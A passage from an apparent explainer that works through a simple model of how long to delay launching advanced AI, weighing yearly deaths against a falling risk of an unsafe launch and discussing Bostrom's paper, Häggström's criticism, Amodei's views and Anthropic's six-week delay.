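| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If people have 40 years left on average, each has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year the launch is delayed. Suppose the risk of an unsafe launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18% and raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. This only offsets the chance of dying during that year, so a long delay isn't worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%, and people should keep waiting until the risk has fallen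 to about 19%.

In the top row, nobody learns how to make AI safer, so waiting only leads to more deaths. This puts numbers on Amodei's question about how to use the extra time. If he is right that a year or two of work would greatly reduce the risk, something like the 50% row applies, and the model supports a delay of a year or two when the starting risk is 20%.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom mentions are about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At the lower rate, a risk that started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year would justify waiting for years instead of months.

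Counting future generations can change the answer far more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could then be best if they lowered the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom presents the paper as one perspective among several and says other factors would matter to an overall judgement. In many of the cases he tried, he favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Amodei's point about weak models supports this order, because researchers can learn more from a pause when they have a capable system to study. But such a pause would come when the temptation to deploy was strongest, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

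The best length of a delay therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls, and nobody has measured that. Anthropic says it will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A count of 18,000 fixed security issues doesn't show how much safer the next model will be. A legislature that requires companies to wait could also require them to say beforehand what they will test and which results would make them wait longer. It could pay outside researchers to spend the same months on questions the companies have little reason to study, such as how rival governments would respond to a national laboratory.
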